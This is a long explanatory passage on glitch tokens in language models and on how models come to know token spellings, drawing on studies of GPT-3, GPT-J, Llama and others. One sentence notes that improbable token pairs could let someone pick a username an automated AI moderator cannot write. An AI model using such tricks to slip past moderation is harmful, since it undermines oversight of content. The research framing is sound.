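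Some of the tokens on the behavioural lists are certainly not under-trained. Li and colleagues' examples include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 spelled "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", and "Assuming", which an older OpenAI model failed to repeat. They also counted how often each model's glitch tokens occur in three public datasets of instructions and conversations. Vicuna-13B's glitch tokens are about 5 per cent of its vocabulary but make up 6.7 per cent of the tokens in one dataset, Alpaca-52k. Li and colleagues conclude that glitch tokens are common in real text. A simpler explanation is that the tests also flag ordinary tokens that the model handles badly.

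The two sizes of Llama 2 share a vocabulary and, according to Li and colleagues, a training dataset, so they should have almost the same under-trained tokens. Yet their lists of glitch tokens overlapped by only about 34 per cent. Much of each list must therefore depend on the particular model or prompt.

Detectors that look for undertrained tokens make the opposite error. Most of the suspicious tokens in OLMo v1.7 passed Land and Bartolo's prompts, and the merge fragments that Sun and colleagues identified without prompting a model probably include many that a model can repeat. If a glitch token is defined by its behaviour, the tokens that pass such tests are false positives.

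*GlitchPatch* replaces a glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same string, choosing the sequence that works best in trial prompts. After the replacement, the models passed all three tests for an average of 85 per cent of their glitch tokens. This suggests that most failures come from the token, not from the string or the question. The result doesn't show that these tokens were under-trained, because splitting a well-trained word into shorter pieces could also make it easier to spell or count.

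The behavioural lists have a further problem for studying how a token's rarity in training affects spelling. If failing to spell a token is enough to make it a glitch token, then glitch tokens are hard to spell partly by definition. A fair test has to choose tokens by something other than spelling, such as how often they occurred in training.

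## What happens when a model is asked to repeat a glitch token

Repeating a string should be one of the easiest tasks for a language model, because the answer is already in the prompt. Models copy meaningless strings well if the tokenizer splits them into ordinary tokens. When a model fails to copy a glitch token, its wrong answer often gives some indication of where the copying failed.

### A copying test with three examples

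GPT-2 and GPT-J only continue text, and requests such as "Please repeat the string" almost never worked on them. Rumbelow and Watkins gave them a pattern to continue. The first three lines each showed a string in quotation marks, an arrow and the same string again, using "Turntable", " expectation" (with a space in front) and "215". The fourth line showed an anomalous token and an arrow, and the model had to write the rest. They tested 85 anomalous tokens and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

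| Model | Embeddings | Anomalous tokens repeated (of 85) | Words repeated (of 100) | Nonsense repeated (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | tied | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | tied | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | separate | 17 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J copied all 200 comparison strings but only a fifth of the anomalous tokens, so the problem isn't that the strings are unfamiliar. Similarly, a reader of the post noticed that ChatGPT repeated "rawdownload" correctly when the prompt had no quotation marks around it but failed when it did. The tokenizer uses the glitch token "rawdownload" when the word follows a quotation mark, but splits it into " raw" and "download" when it follows a space.

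It is harder to say why GPT2-xl did so much better than GPT-J, a larger model. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, which would fit the distances they measured in all three models. Another reader pointed to GPT-J's separate embedding and unembedding matrices, but GPT2-small uses one matrix for both and did just as badly. Comparing these three models can't settle the question, because they also differ in size and training text. The list of tokens may be biased too, because it began with tokens near the centroid, where GPT2-small and GPT-J have their anomalous tokens.

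### How GPT-3's answers went wrong

The strangest answers came from davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Rumbelow and Watkins put each of the 50,257 tokens into a "Please repeat" prompt at temperature 0 and kept the few thousand that the model didn't repeat. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, which left 374 tokens.

They classed 241 of the 374 as "merely confused". Many of these are the ends of familiar words, and ChatGPT tended to complete them, repeating "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". They called the other 133 "truly weird", though they admitted that the definition was fuzzy. Rumbelow and Watkins tested these 133 with twelve wordings of the request, often several times each, and collected many thousands of answers. The main kinds of failure were these:

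| Failure | Token in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | " guiIcon" | "idiosyncrasy" |
| Truncation | " TPPStreamerBot" | "The string is 'TPP practition'." |
| Naming another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Evasion | "StreamerBot" | "I don't know what you're talking about" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |

The model also spelled out unrelated strings letter by letter, as it did with " TheNitromeFan".

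Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15 per cent of all answers contained " newcom". When asked to repeat " TheNitrome", for example, the model answered, "You can't repeat back the string ' newcom'." The token " newcom" is a fragment of "newcomer", and the GPT models could repeat it without trouble. The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, but less often. One reader suggested that the training text included pages processed by a program that cuts words down to their stems. Another replied that this might explain why the fragments are in the vocabulary, but not why the model wrote them in place of glitch tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-J didn't do this, and OpenAI never released GPT-3's embeddings, so the cause remains unknown.

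Truncation happened with long tokens that contain another glitch token. The tokenizer probably explains some cases. The vocabulary contains "TPPStreamerBot" without a space in front, so the tokenizer almost certainly split the version with a space into several tokens, of which only "StreamerBot" was a glitch token. The model copied "TPP" and replaced the rest. Other answers, such as "buyable newcom", are harder to explain this way. If that was a response to the single token "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", the token's vector must have contained some information about how the string begins.

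Evasions such as "I can't hear you" and "You said 'string'" are plausible replies to someone who asks for a string to be repeated but doesn't supply one. An input vector that carries almost no information would leave the model in much the same position. This doesn't explain the insults, which the model produced for only a few tokens.

Many of the answers changed from one run to the next, even at temperature 0. The model answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the cause was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a token's score can vary slightly between runs. This usually has no effect, because the highest score is well ahead of the second. But when two scores are almost equal, a tiny change can decide which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that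 token. If this explanation is right, the answers varied because no token had a clear lead.

### The input vector or the output vector

A model can fail to copy a token for two reasons. The token's input vector may not identify it, which leaves the network with nothing to copy, or the network may identify the token but fail to give it the highest score because of the token's output vector. In the first case, the model should also do badly on questions about the token that don't require writing it. In the second, it should answer those questions well but rarely write the token in response to any prompt.

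Another reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's post asked text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, to list words associated with each glitch token. For " gmaxwell", a Bitcoin developer's username, the list included "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin", so the token's input vector clearly carried useful information. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", the list began with "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate".

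These words fit the answer "distribute" that ChatGPT gave when asked to repeat the token. In a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one user noted that text-davinci-003 also said "distribute" very reliably, while text-davinci-002 said "disperse". The models therefore treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a word about distributing things, which is an input fault. Nobody has explained how its vector came to have that meaning.

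ChatGPT also repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", " guiActiveUn" as " reception" and " Smartstocks" as "Followers". These wrong answers differ, so the tokens' input vectors are not all identical. The "182" may come from the subreddit r/counting, where the user TheNitromeFan posted numbers.

Some tokens that davinci-instruct-beta failed to repeat appeared in its answers about other tokens. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked it to repeat a Japanese game term that Google translates as "dragon caller", it sometimes wrote " Dragonbound". When asked to repeat " Dragonbound", it always wrote "Deity". This suggests that the output vector for " Dragonbound" worked and the input vector didn't, although the model may have written the name using several shorter tokens.

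*′ petertodd’’s last stand* (Watkins, 2024) avoids this doubt by recording the scores of individual tokens. Watkins had noticed that text-davinci-003 usually changed the subject when asked for a poem about " petertodd", another Bitcoin developer's name and the most notorious glitch token. In one run of 2,000 poems, 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", a character from a mobile game, and only 12 mentioned " petertodd".

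He then wrote 4,608 versions of the request, asking for poems, jokes, obituaries and other texts in various tones. Each prompt included the start of the assistant's reply, stopping just before the subject's name, and he recorded the five highest-scoring next tokens. The glitch tokens " Skydragon" and " Leilan" each had an average probability of about 22 per cent, and " Leilan" reached 90 per cent on one prompt, so its output vector could give it by far the highest score. (The percentages are slightly too high because he calculated them from the top five tokens alone.) The same model wrote poems about made-up names when asked, so an unfamiliar subject wasn't enough to make it switch subjects.

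### Can an output vector make a token impossible to write?

Some output vectors can never win, whatever the rest of the network does. Suppose the output vector of a glitch token g is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors:

v_g = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_nv_n, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

For any final state h, the token's score is then

v_g · h = a₁(v₁ · h) + a₂(v₂ · h) + … + a_n(v_n · h)

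If a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so at least one of those tokens will always score as high or higher. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the vectors, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A token strictly inside the hull can therefore never have the highest score. This is called the interior-point argument.

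Suppose three ordinary tokens have output vectors A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (−2, −2), and a glitch token has G = (0.4, 0.4). G is inside the triangle they form, because 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2C = (0.4, 0.4). Even if the final state points in the same direction as G, A and B score higher. A final state of (1, 1) gives scores of 2 for A, 2 for B, −4 for C and 0.8 for G, so G's probability is about 13 per cent. A longer final state in the same direction, (3, 3), gives scores of 6, 6, −12 and 2.4, and G's probability falls to about 1 per cent. The model would never write G at temperature 0, but occasionally would at higher temperatures, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

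The argument doesn't necessarily apply to glitch tokens, because a token can be close to the centroid without being inside the hull. Many glitch tokens are close to the centroid, which always lies in the hull because it is an average of all the vectors. If G is (1.2, 1.2) instead, the centroid of the four vectors is (0.3, 0.3) and G is still the nearest of them to it. Yet for the final state (1, 1), G scores 2.4, while A and B score 2. With hundreds of dimensions, a vector has many more directions in which it can extend outside the hull. For an open model, a standard linear-programming calculation can determine whether any h gives the token the highest score.

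The argument also applies only to output embeddings. The very small distances in GPT-J are for its input embeddings, so they don't show that GPT-J is unable to write those tokens. In GPT2-xl, the token farthest from the centroid is "rawdownload", and the farthest point in any set is a corner of the set's convex hull. Some final state therefore gives "rawdownload" the highest score, though the network may never produce that state. Some models also add a separate constant to each token's score, so the position of a token's vector doesn't alone determine whether the token can get the highest score.

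A token outside the hull can still be practically impossible to output. Training lowers the scores of unused tokens in the contexts the model reads, and the network may never learn to produce a final state that favours one of them. This problem is probably more common than a strictly interior vector. Unlike an interior vector, it depends on the prompt, so a different prompt might elicit the token.

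### Why Watkins withdrew the word "unspeakable"

Rumbelow and Watkins first called these tokens "unspeakable" because GPT-3 seemed unable to write them. Watkins took this back later in 2023 in *The “spelling miracle”*, after trying many more prompts and finding that GPT-3 could output all of the glitch tokens but rarely did. He described this as a kind of "avoidance pressure" against the obvious next token. That phrase describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it, and low scores left over from training would produce the same behaviour.

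In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta answered every request to repeat the token "?????-?????-" with the same crude insult. Watkins reran this and some of his other early prompts at the end of the year, before OpenAI shut down the GPT-3 models. This time the model repeated the token correctly in about 97 per cent of runs and gave the insult in the rest. OpenAI had evidently changed the model, though Watkins saw no obvious reason why it would. He judged from the scores on another prompt that the changes were small.

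If he was right, a small adjustment made the model nearly always repeat a token that it had never repeated before. That would be surprising if the token's output vector had been deep inside the hull. OpenAI retired all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so nobody can now check this on the original model.

### Glitch tokens in later chat models

ChatGPT became able to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" around 14 February 2023, nine days after the original post. Watkins later concluded that OpenAI had probably switched ChatGPT to a version of GPT-3.5 with the new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, rather than patching the glitch as many people had assumed. The new tokenizer splits the string into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", which are all ordinary tokens.

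The new vocabulary also had glitch tokens. Adam Yedidia (2023), in *SmartyHeaderCode*, searched its last 2,000 entries (98,000 to 99,999) because later entries tend to be longer and rarer. Among those made only of Roman letters and spaces, he found three that the models couldn't repeat: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". GPT-4 mostly responded as if the token weren't there, while GPT-3.5 gave more varied answers. In one test at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 repeated "SmartyHeaderCode" as "AndHashCode" and "APolynomial" as "A polynomial". When asked to repeat "HelloAPolynomial", it wrote only "Hello".

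GPT-3.5's answer "A polynomial" keeps the meaning but not the exact form, so the input vector must have carried some information. Yedidia also found many names from computer code that the models repeated correctly but sometimes misspelled. GPT-3.5 occasionally had trouble repeating word endings such as "ournemouth", but GPT-4 almost always repeated them.

GPT-4 had trouble with " davidjl" even though OpenAI had built a new vocabulary since GPT-2. The username got an entry again because it was frequent enough in the text used to build the new vocabulary. Willison gives the token's number as 23,282, but that is its number in GPT-2's vocabulary. In GPT-4's, it is among the last 2,000.

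A reader of Yedidia's post searched entries 86,000 to 96,000 and found more glitch tokens, including three with consecutive numbers, "useRal", "useRalative" and "useRalativeImagePath". Merge fragments typically have neighbouring numbers. The post *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens* (2023) sorts the results of a wider search into four categories. One contains "polysemantic" tokens, such as " ForCanBeConverted", which the models interpret least consistently.

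When OpenAI changed the vocabulary again for GPT-4o, different tokens failed, including the polluted Chinese phrases. GPT-5's answer for the Abkhaz word for "population" was wrong but close in meaning, so the mistake resembles "A polynomial" more than "distribute". One word isn't enough to estimate GPT-5's failure rate, especially since Finke chose it because he expected it to fail.

Failures are easier to count in open models. *GlitchPatch* reports about 146,000 failed repetitions in ten models, but many of these involve ordinary tokens, so the total is a poor estimate of how many tokens behave like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

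### Pairs of tokens that fail together

Yedidia suspected that a single rare token was just an easy way to make an unlikely string, and that a model might also fail on unlikely combinations of ordinary tokens. To test this on GPT-2, he built a string by repeatedly choosing the least likely next token, leaving out the known anomalous ones. GPT-2 made several errors when asked to repeat it, but correctly copied a random string of letters of the same length. However, the test didn't isolate the effect of unlikely combinations, because the string included "arnaev" and "oppable", both on the list of 241 "merely confused" tokens.

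Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more carefully in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. Many tokenizers merge bytes instead of characters, which produces the partial UTF-8 sequences that Land and Bartolo left out of their tests. The Japanese character ミ takes three bytes. In the paper's example "サーミ能", one token contains "サー" and the first two bytes of ミ, and the next contains the last byte of ミ and "能". Neither token is valid text by itself, and each can appear only next to a token that completes its character.

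They looked for pairs of these incomplete tokens whose bytes combine into valid text but mix writing systems, since such pairs should almost never occur in training. They call these pairs improbable bigrams. To rule out under-trained tokens, they ranked each model's vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the half that looked less trained. They built up to 100 improbable bigrams for each of five models and matched each one with a pair of complete tokens that ranked as slightly less trained.

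The researchers used four prompts. One was an instruction to repeat the phrase exactly. The others, such as a question about the phrase's meaning, would normally lead the model to repeat it. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong on all four prompts. In a second experiment, they split each phrase at character boundaries before tokenizing it, so that the model received ミ as a whole character.

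| Model | Improbable bigrams that failed | Pairs of complete tokens that failed | Same improbable phrases, split by character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The indicators are imperfect, so some tokens in the upper half of the ranking may have had little training. But the pairs of complete tokens came from the same half and rarely failed, so undertraining of individual tokens can't explain most of the difference.

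The strings weren't too strange to copy. As the last column shows, four of the five models did better when the phrase was split by character, although the tokenizer never produces those sequences and the models had to copy more tokens. Command R did slightly worse. Jang and colleagues suggest that its much larger vocabulary might be involved, but couldn't confirm this.

They propose that a model learns an incomplete token almost entirely through the few tokens that normally appear beside it. The leftover bytes could belong to many unrelated characters, so the token's vector means little until the network combines it with the next token's. The network does this badly when the neighbour is unfamiliar. Neither token has this fault on its own, so detectors that test one token at a time can't find it.

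Jang and colleagues point out that failures like these might cause a model editing code to corrupt a variable name, and that someone could choose a username that an automated moderator can't write. They recommend removing incomplete tokens from the vocabulary before training, or building it with merges that never cross a character boundary. Either change would prevent improbable bigrams but leave merge fragments such as "useRalative", which are made of complete characters.

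## How a model learns the spelling of ordinary tokens

To interpret a garbled spelling of a glitch token, we need to know how well the same model spells ordinary tokens. GPT-3 spells most of them correctly. In *The “spelling miracle”*, Watkins tested davinci-instruct-beta, the model that gave the strangest answers about glitch tokens, on 500 random tokens made only of letters, with or without a leading space. The prompt gave one example, " table" spelled as T-A-B-L-E, and asked the model to spell another token in the same format. The model spelled 420 correctly (84 per cent). A run over about 60 per cent of the vocabulary gave roughly 85 per cent accuracy, and Watkins expected more careful prompts to do better.

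The phrase "spelling miracle" comes from a team at Google trying to make image generators draw text correctly. In *Character-aware models improve visual text rendering* (2022), they reported that large enough language models spell almost perfectly without seeing any letters, while models of the size that image generators use lack basic spelling knowledge.

### The 80 misspellings

The model's 80 wrong answers mostly resemble the right ones. Watkins sorted them into groups, some of which overlap, and his post lists 77 of them:

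| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds roughly right | 20 | " align" as ALINE |
| Starts correctly, then goes wrong | 14 | " Pyongyang" as PYONGNAM |
| Drifts into another word | 7 | " redundancy" as REDUCATION |
| Letters missing | 6 | " sediment" as SEDMENT |
| Right letters in the wrong order | 6 | " Thrones" as THORNES |
| A related word | 6 | " justification" as JUDGEMENT |
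| Word ending spelled as the whole word | 6 | "pected" as EXPECT |
| Right start and end, wrong middle | 3 | " manslaughter" as MANSTERDER |
| Other | 9 | " fingertips" as TINGLES |

The test program cut off each answer at the length of the token, so "pected" came out as EXPECT when the model would have continued to EXPECTED. The model also began "uthor" with A-U-T-H-O and "cerned" with C-O-N-C-E-R. Text rarely contains these endings except as part of the longer word, so the model probably treats them as the whole word.

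The errors that sound right are harder to explain. Watkins calls it a mystery how a model that has never heard speech could spell by sound. Some of these spellings may come from the training text, since people also misspell words by sound. For example, the model spelled " Mohammed" as MOHAMED, which is a common spelling of the name. But this doesn't explain INDEAD for "Indeed" or QUEAU for "Queue".

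A few errors come from the prompt. The model spelled "ktop" as T-A-B-L, copying the example word, " table". When Watkins replaced " table" with "wings" or "crush", the model wrote T-A-P-O, which is still wrong but no longer a copy. It misspelled " Taliban" after the " table" example and spelled it correctly after the other two examples. The 16 per cent error rate depends partly on the wording of the test.

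A model writes a spelling one letter at a time, and each letter becomes part of the text it continues. Watkins's tool SpellGPT records the likely letters at each step and draws them as a spelling tree. Each point in the tree has up to 27 branches, one for each letter and one for stopping. The answer at temperature 0 is a single path through the tree. Writing letter by letter helps explain how a spelling can drift into another word. Once the model has written R-E-D-U for " redundancy", those letters also fit "reduction", and the last three fit "education", so the next letter can continue one of those words instead.

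### Reading letters from the embeddings

Researchers use probes to look for spelling knowledge inside a model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a vector. Researchers train it on some of the vocabulary and test it on the rest. As a control, they repeat the procedure with random vectors, which contain no information about spelling.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained 26 probes for each model, one per letter, to predict whether a token contains that letter. Half of the tokens in each test contained the letter, so guessing would score about 50. They kept words with the same dictionary form, such as "cat" and "cats", together in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe couldn't rely on a near-identical word from training. For GPT-J they reported an F1 score of 93.7, compared with 48.4 for random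 vectors.

93.7 is too high to be an average over the alphabet. In the published breakdown by letter, the vowels A, E, O and U score between 83 and 86, and only rare letters such as J, Q and Z score above 93. Sato and Sasano concluded that the published averages are really the scores for the letter Z. When they repeated the test on GPT-J, accuracy was 88.0 per cent, falling to 84.0 per cent when they compared only tokens of similar length. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can get some answers right from length alone. GPT-2 scored 79.4 and 75.5 per cent on the same two tests. These scores are still far above chance, so the embeddings do contain information about letters.

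Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, tested whether a token's full spelling can be recovered from its embedding, which is harder than recovering which letters it contains. They trained a small model, called a probe, to write out a token's spelling from its embedding alone, using 32,000 tokens for training and 1,000 others for testing. The probe spelled 32.9 per cent of the test tokens exactly for GPT-2 Medium, and 31.8 per cent for the large version of RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. With random vectors it spelled none.

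Some of that success came from similar words, since a probe trained on "dog" has an easier time with "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed from the training set the 20 tokens with embeddings closest to each test token, the scores fell to 17.9 per cent for GPT-2 and 18.2 per cent for RoBERTa. The claim that embeddings contain the spelling of "up to a third of the vocabulary" is true only of the easier test, which leaves those tokens in. In the harder test, the probe could hardly spell any RoBERTa token of six or more letters.

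Its mistakes resemble GPT-3's. It spelled " Reed" as "Redd", "Copy" as "Cople" and " metals" as "metrys". Itzhak and Levy also tried GloVe, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. Their probe correctly spelled only 2 per cent of GloVe's words, compared with 43 per cent of the smaller RoBERTa's whole words, in both cases without removing similar words. The words that tend to occur near a word, at least as GloVe records them, therefore provide little information about its spelling.

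### A direction for each first letter

The probes in both studies are neural networks with several layers, which can combine the numbers in an embedding in complicated ways. A linear probe only takes the dot product of the embedding with a fixed list of weights and adds a constant, and the sign of the total gives the answer. If a linear probe can detect a letter, that letter corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, and a token contains the letter if its embedding points far enough in that direction.

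In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, Watkins and Joseph Bloom found that linear probes for the presence of a letter did almost as well as Kaushal and Mahowald's more complex ones. But GPT-J itself couldn't do this in a single step. When asked whether a word contained a given letter, it tended to answer "Y" to everything, even for words it could spell correctly. Watkins and Bloom therefore turned to first letters, which GPT-J could name in one step.

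Watkins and Bloom trained 26 linear probes, one for each first letter, and treated each probe's weights as a vector. They predicted a token's first letter by choosing the letter whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the token's embedding. This was right for about 98.7 per cent of tokens. GPT-J, given two examples and asked for the first letter, was right for about 96.7 per cent. The 98.7 per cent may be slightly too high, because Watkins and Bloom appear to have scored the probes on all 46,893 alphabetic tokens, including those used to train them.

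A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether GPT-J uses these directions, Watkins and Bloom removed the direction for the correct first letter from a token's embedding:

e′ = e − ((e · p) / (p · p)) · p

Here e is the embedding and p is the probe vector. The new embedding e′ is perpendicular to p, so by that probe's measure the token no longer begins with the letter. When e′ replaced e in the prompt for more than 1,000 random tokens, GPT-J still named the correct first letter for about 94.5 per cent of them. When it was wrong, it named the token's second letter about half the time.

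One reason for the small effect is that removing a letter's direction from an embedding sets that letter's score to zero, which can still be the highest score. Suppose the vector for P is (1, 0), the vector for E is (−0.6, −0.8), and " peace" has the embedding (0.5, 2). The dot products are 0.5 for P and −1.9 for E. Removing the P direction leaves (0, 2), which gives scores of 0 for P and −1.6 for E, so P still has the highest score. If the embedding were (0.5, −0.2), removing the P direction would change P's score from 0.5 to 0 and E's from −0.14 to 0.16, so E would have the highest score.

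Watkins and Bloom found that, across all the alphabetic tokens, the probe for the correct first letter still had the highest similarity after the removal for 74.4 per cent. For about two-thirds of the others, the probe with the highest similarity matched another letter in the token, most often the second. They took this as support for the idea that GPT-J compares an embedding with all 26 directions. If GPT-J did only that, its accuracy should have fallen to about 74 per cent, but it stayed at 94.5. The embedding must therefore carry first-letter information outside the direction they removed, and GPT-J must be able to use it.

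### Which layers produce the spelling

GPT-J's embeddings reveal the first letter of almost every token, but spelling a token also requires the other letters in the right order. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Tatsuya Hiraoka and Kentaro Inui studied spelling in four models of about 7 billion parameters. They used only single tokens of five or more lower-case letters with a space in front, and showed each model three examples. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4 per cent of its tokens exactly, while Amber, an open research model with a vocabulary of only 32,000 entries, spelled 58.9 per cent exactly. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell with each later letter.

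Hiraoka and Inui then trained a probe for each letter position, using small neural networks because linear probes failed on these embeddings. From the embeddings alone, the probes predicted the first letter more than 80 per cent of the time in Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, but did steadily worse on later letters. Accuracy was much lower for Amber, even on the first letter. It isn't clear why linear probes work so well on GPT-J but failed here. Watkins and Bloom had more tokens to train on, 46,893 compared with 19,724 for Llama 3, and the models differ too.

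To see where the later letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui applied the same probes to the output of every layer. To predict the third letter of " token", for example, they used the model's internal state just after it had written "t" and "o". In most of the models, the probes improved over the early layers, got worse in the middle and then improved sharply at one layer, which they call the breakthrough. In Llama 3 8B, this layer comes a little before the halfway point. In all four models except Amber, attention to the token being spelled is also highest at this layer.

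They interpret this as the model rebuilding the spelling in its middle and later layers instead of reading it from the embedding. Another experiment fits this interpretation. When they switched off the 100 neurons that contributed most to each letter position in Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell only a little on the first two letters but much more on later ones.

High probe accuracy in the last few layers is weak evidence for this account. The model chooses its next letter from the state in those layers, so a probe there has to do well if the model spells well. The model can also use the letters it has already written. After l-a-n-g-u-a, it needs little from the embedding of " language" to continue with "g". The later layers may therefore be doing something like ordinary text prediction, one letter at a time, with the token as a guide. That would fit the many GPT-3 errors that begin correctly and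 end in a different word.

This would also explain why models find it easier to spell a word in order than to name the letter at a given position. Hiraoka and Inui found that a token's length, from 5 to 14 letters, made little difference to whether a model spelled it correctly. In *CharBench*, a set of letter-level tests, Uzan and Pinter (2026) found that models answer questions about letter position less accurately as the token containing the letter gets longer. When a model spells a word in order, it can use the letters it has already written, which it doesn't have when it must name the seventh letter directly.

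### Where the letters come from: grammar and letter patterns

Grammar gives a model some clues to a token's letters. According to Kaushal and Mahowald, about 12 per cent of American English words contain a "y", but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so a model that recognises adverbs can guess "y" with some success. Plural nouns similarly tend to contain an "s".

To test how much of this knowledge comes from grammar, Kaushal and Mahowald trained letter probes on grammatical labels alone. Labels from a standard language-processing program gave an average score of 52.3, barely above the control's 49.7, while labels computed from GPT-J's embeddings gave 61.2. Both sets of labels worked best for letters such as "s" and "y". Probes trained on the full embeddings score far higher, so grammar can account for only a small part of the knowledge. Watkins gives the example of "Phoenix", which GPT-3 associates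 with a city and a mythical bird, though neither association helps much with spelling the word.

Sato and Sasano tried to separate the sources by training small GPT-style models on altered text. In one version, they replaced each token's string with a random string, always the same one for that token. This preserves grammar and meaning but breaks the links between spelling and meaning. In another, they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred, which removes every pattern except the spaces and capitals. They trained models on each version, using either BPE tokens or whole words as tokens, and then measured how accurately probes could detect letters, with chance at 50 per cent.

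| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Consistent random strings | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Letters replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The drop from the first row to the second shows that links between spelling and meaning matter, such as endings like "-ly" and groups of words like "slip", "slide" and "slope". When Sato and Sasano removed the endings from the training text, accuracy for whole words fell from 61.2 to 57.3 per cent.

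The 58.2 per cent in the last row is more surprising, because random letters have no spelling to learn. The information comes from the tokenizer. The order of its merge rules determines where it cuts a string, so which tokens tend to follow which depends on the letters inside them, and the model learns this pattern. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a tokenizer whose rules they wrote themselves. When they swapped each token for a random one of the same length, the probes' score fell from 62.4 to 50.1 per cent.

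English spelling also limits how letters combine. A word rarely begins with "ck", for example, and "tch" usually follows a short vowel. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano cut ordinary words into groups of three letters, so that " enterprise" became " ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". For tokens at the start of a word, the probes scored 50.1 per cent, no better than chance. For tokens inside a word, where the preceding letters limit what can follow, they scored 80.3 per cent. These tokens have at most three letters, so the scores can't be compared directly with those in the table.

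These models were small, and the sources may matter in different proportions in larger ones. Sato and Sasano also couldn't rule out that the web text contained word lists or explicit spelling rules.

### The same word cut in different ways

Kaushal and Mahowald propose that a model also learns spelling from seeing the same word tokenized in different ways. GPT-J's tokenizer treats " dictionary" as one token, but without the space it splits the word into "d" and "ictionary". The plural with a space becomes " diction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". They estimated that a common long word appears in more than 200 different tokenizations in a sixth of The Pile, GPT-J's training dataset, mostly because of misspellings. A model predicts text better if it treats all of these as the same word. It could learn each connection separately, but learning the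 letters of every token would let it connect all of them, including versions it hasn't seen.

They tested the idea with a simple model called continuous bag of words (CBOW), which learns a vector for each token by predicting it from the tokens around it. They trained six versions on 1.1 billion characters of text. One used whole words and one used GPT-J's normal tokenizer. In the other four, each word had a fixed chance of being split at random into two other valid tokens. For example, "schematics" is normally split into "sche", "mat" and "ics", but might become "schema" and "tics". They then ran their letter probes on the resulting vectors.

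| Tokenization | Probe F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whole words | 60.6 |
| GPT-J's normal tokenizer | 63.2 |
| 5% of words cut at random | 66.0 |
| 10% | 65.6 |
| 20% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 62.3 |

The model's knowledge of letters peaked when Kaushal and Mahowald split 5 to 10 per cent of words at random. Watkins's account puts the peak at 10 per cent, but the score at 5 per cent is slightly higher. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that it declines at higher percentages because, although more random splitting gives the model more evidence about how tokens relate, it also spreads the same text over more tokens, so the model sees each one less often. They think the loss eventually outweighs the gain in a small dataset. They didn't test this by repeating the experiment with more text, which should move the peak to a higher percentage if they are right.

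The largest gain was under three points, and CBOW ignores word order, so this is limited evidence about language models. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *StochasTok*. They randomly varied the tokenization while training language models and found that the models learned more about spelling as a result.

Watkins objects that this explains why knowing the letters would be useful to a model, but not how the model learns them in training. Nobody has traced the steps by which a model learns to spell " cheese" through gradient descent.

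### Spelled-out words, lists and rhymes

Watkins guesses that a model might start from a few words whose spelling is given explicitly in the training text, for example in a badly formatted document with lines such as "isotope i s o t o p e". It could then learn more spellings from alphabetical lists. If "this" regularly comes shortly after "the" in glossaries, it probably also starts with T, and its second letter may well be H. Rhymes in song lyrics could give clues to endings, though they would sometimes mislead. A model that knew how to spell "beat" might conclude from a rhyme that "complete" ends in E-A-T.

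GPT-3's errors fit this idea loosely, since it often gets the start or end of a word right and the middle wrong. Kaushal and Mahowald reasoned that if GPT-J learned spelling mainly from alphabetical lists, its embeddings should reveal first letters much better than later ones. Their probes detected 95.2 per cent of first letters and 94.5 per cent of second letters, and still did better than chance on letters ten or more places into a token. They concluded that lists probably play a role but can't explain most of what the model knows about spelling.

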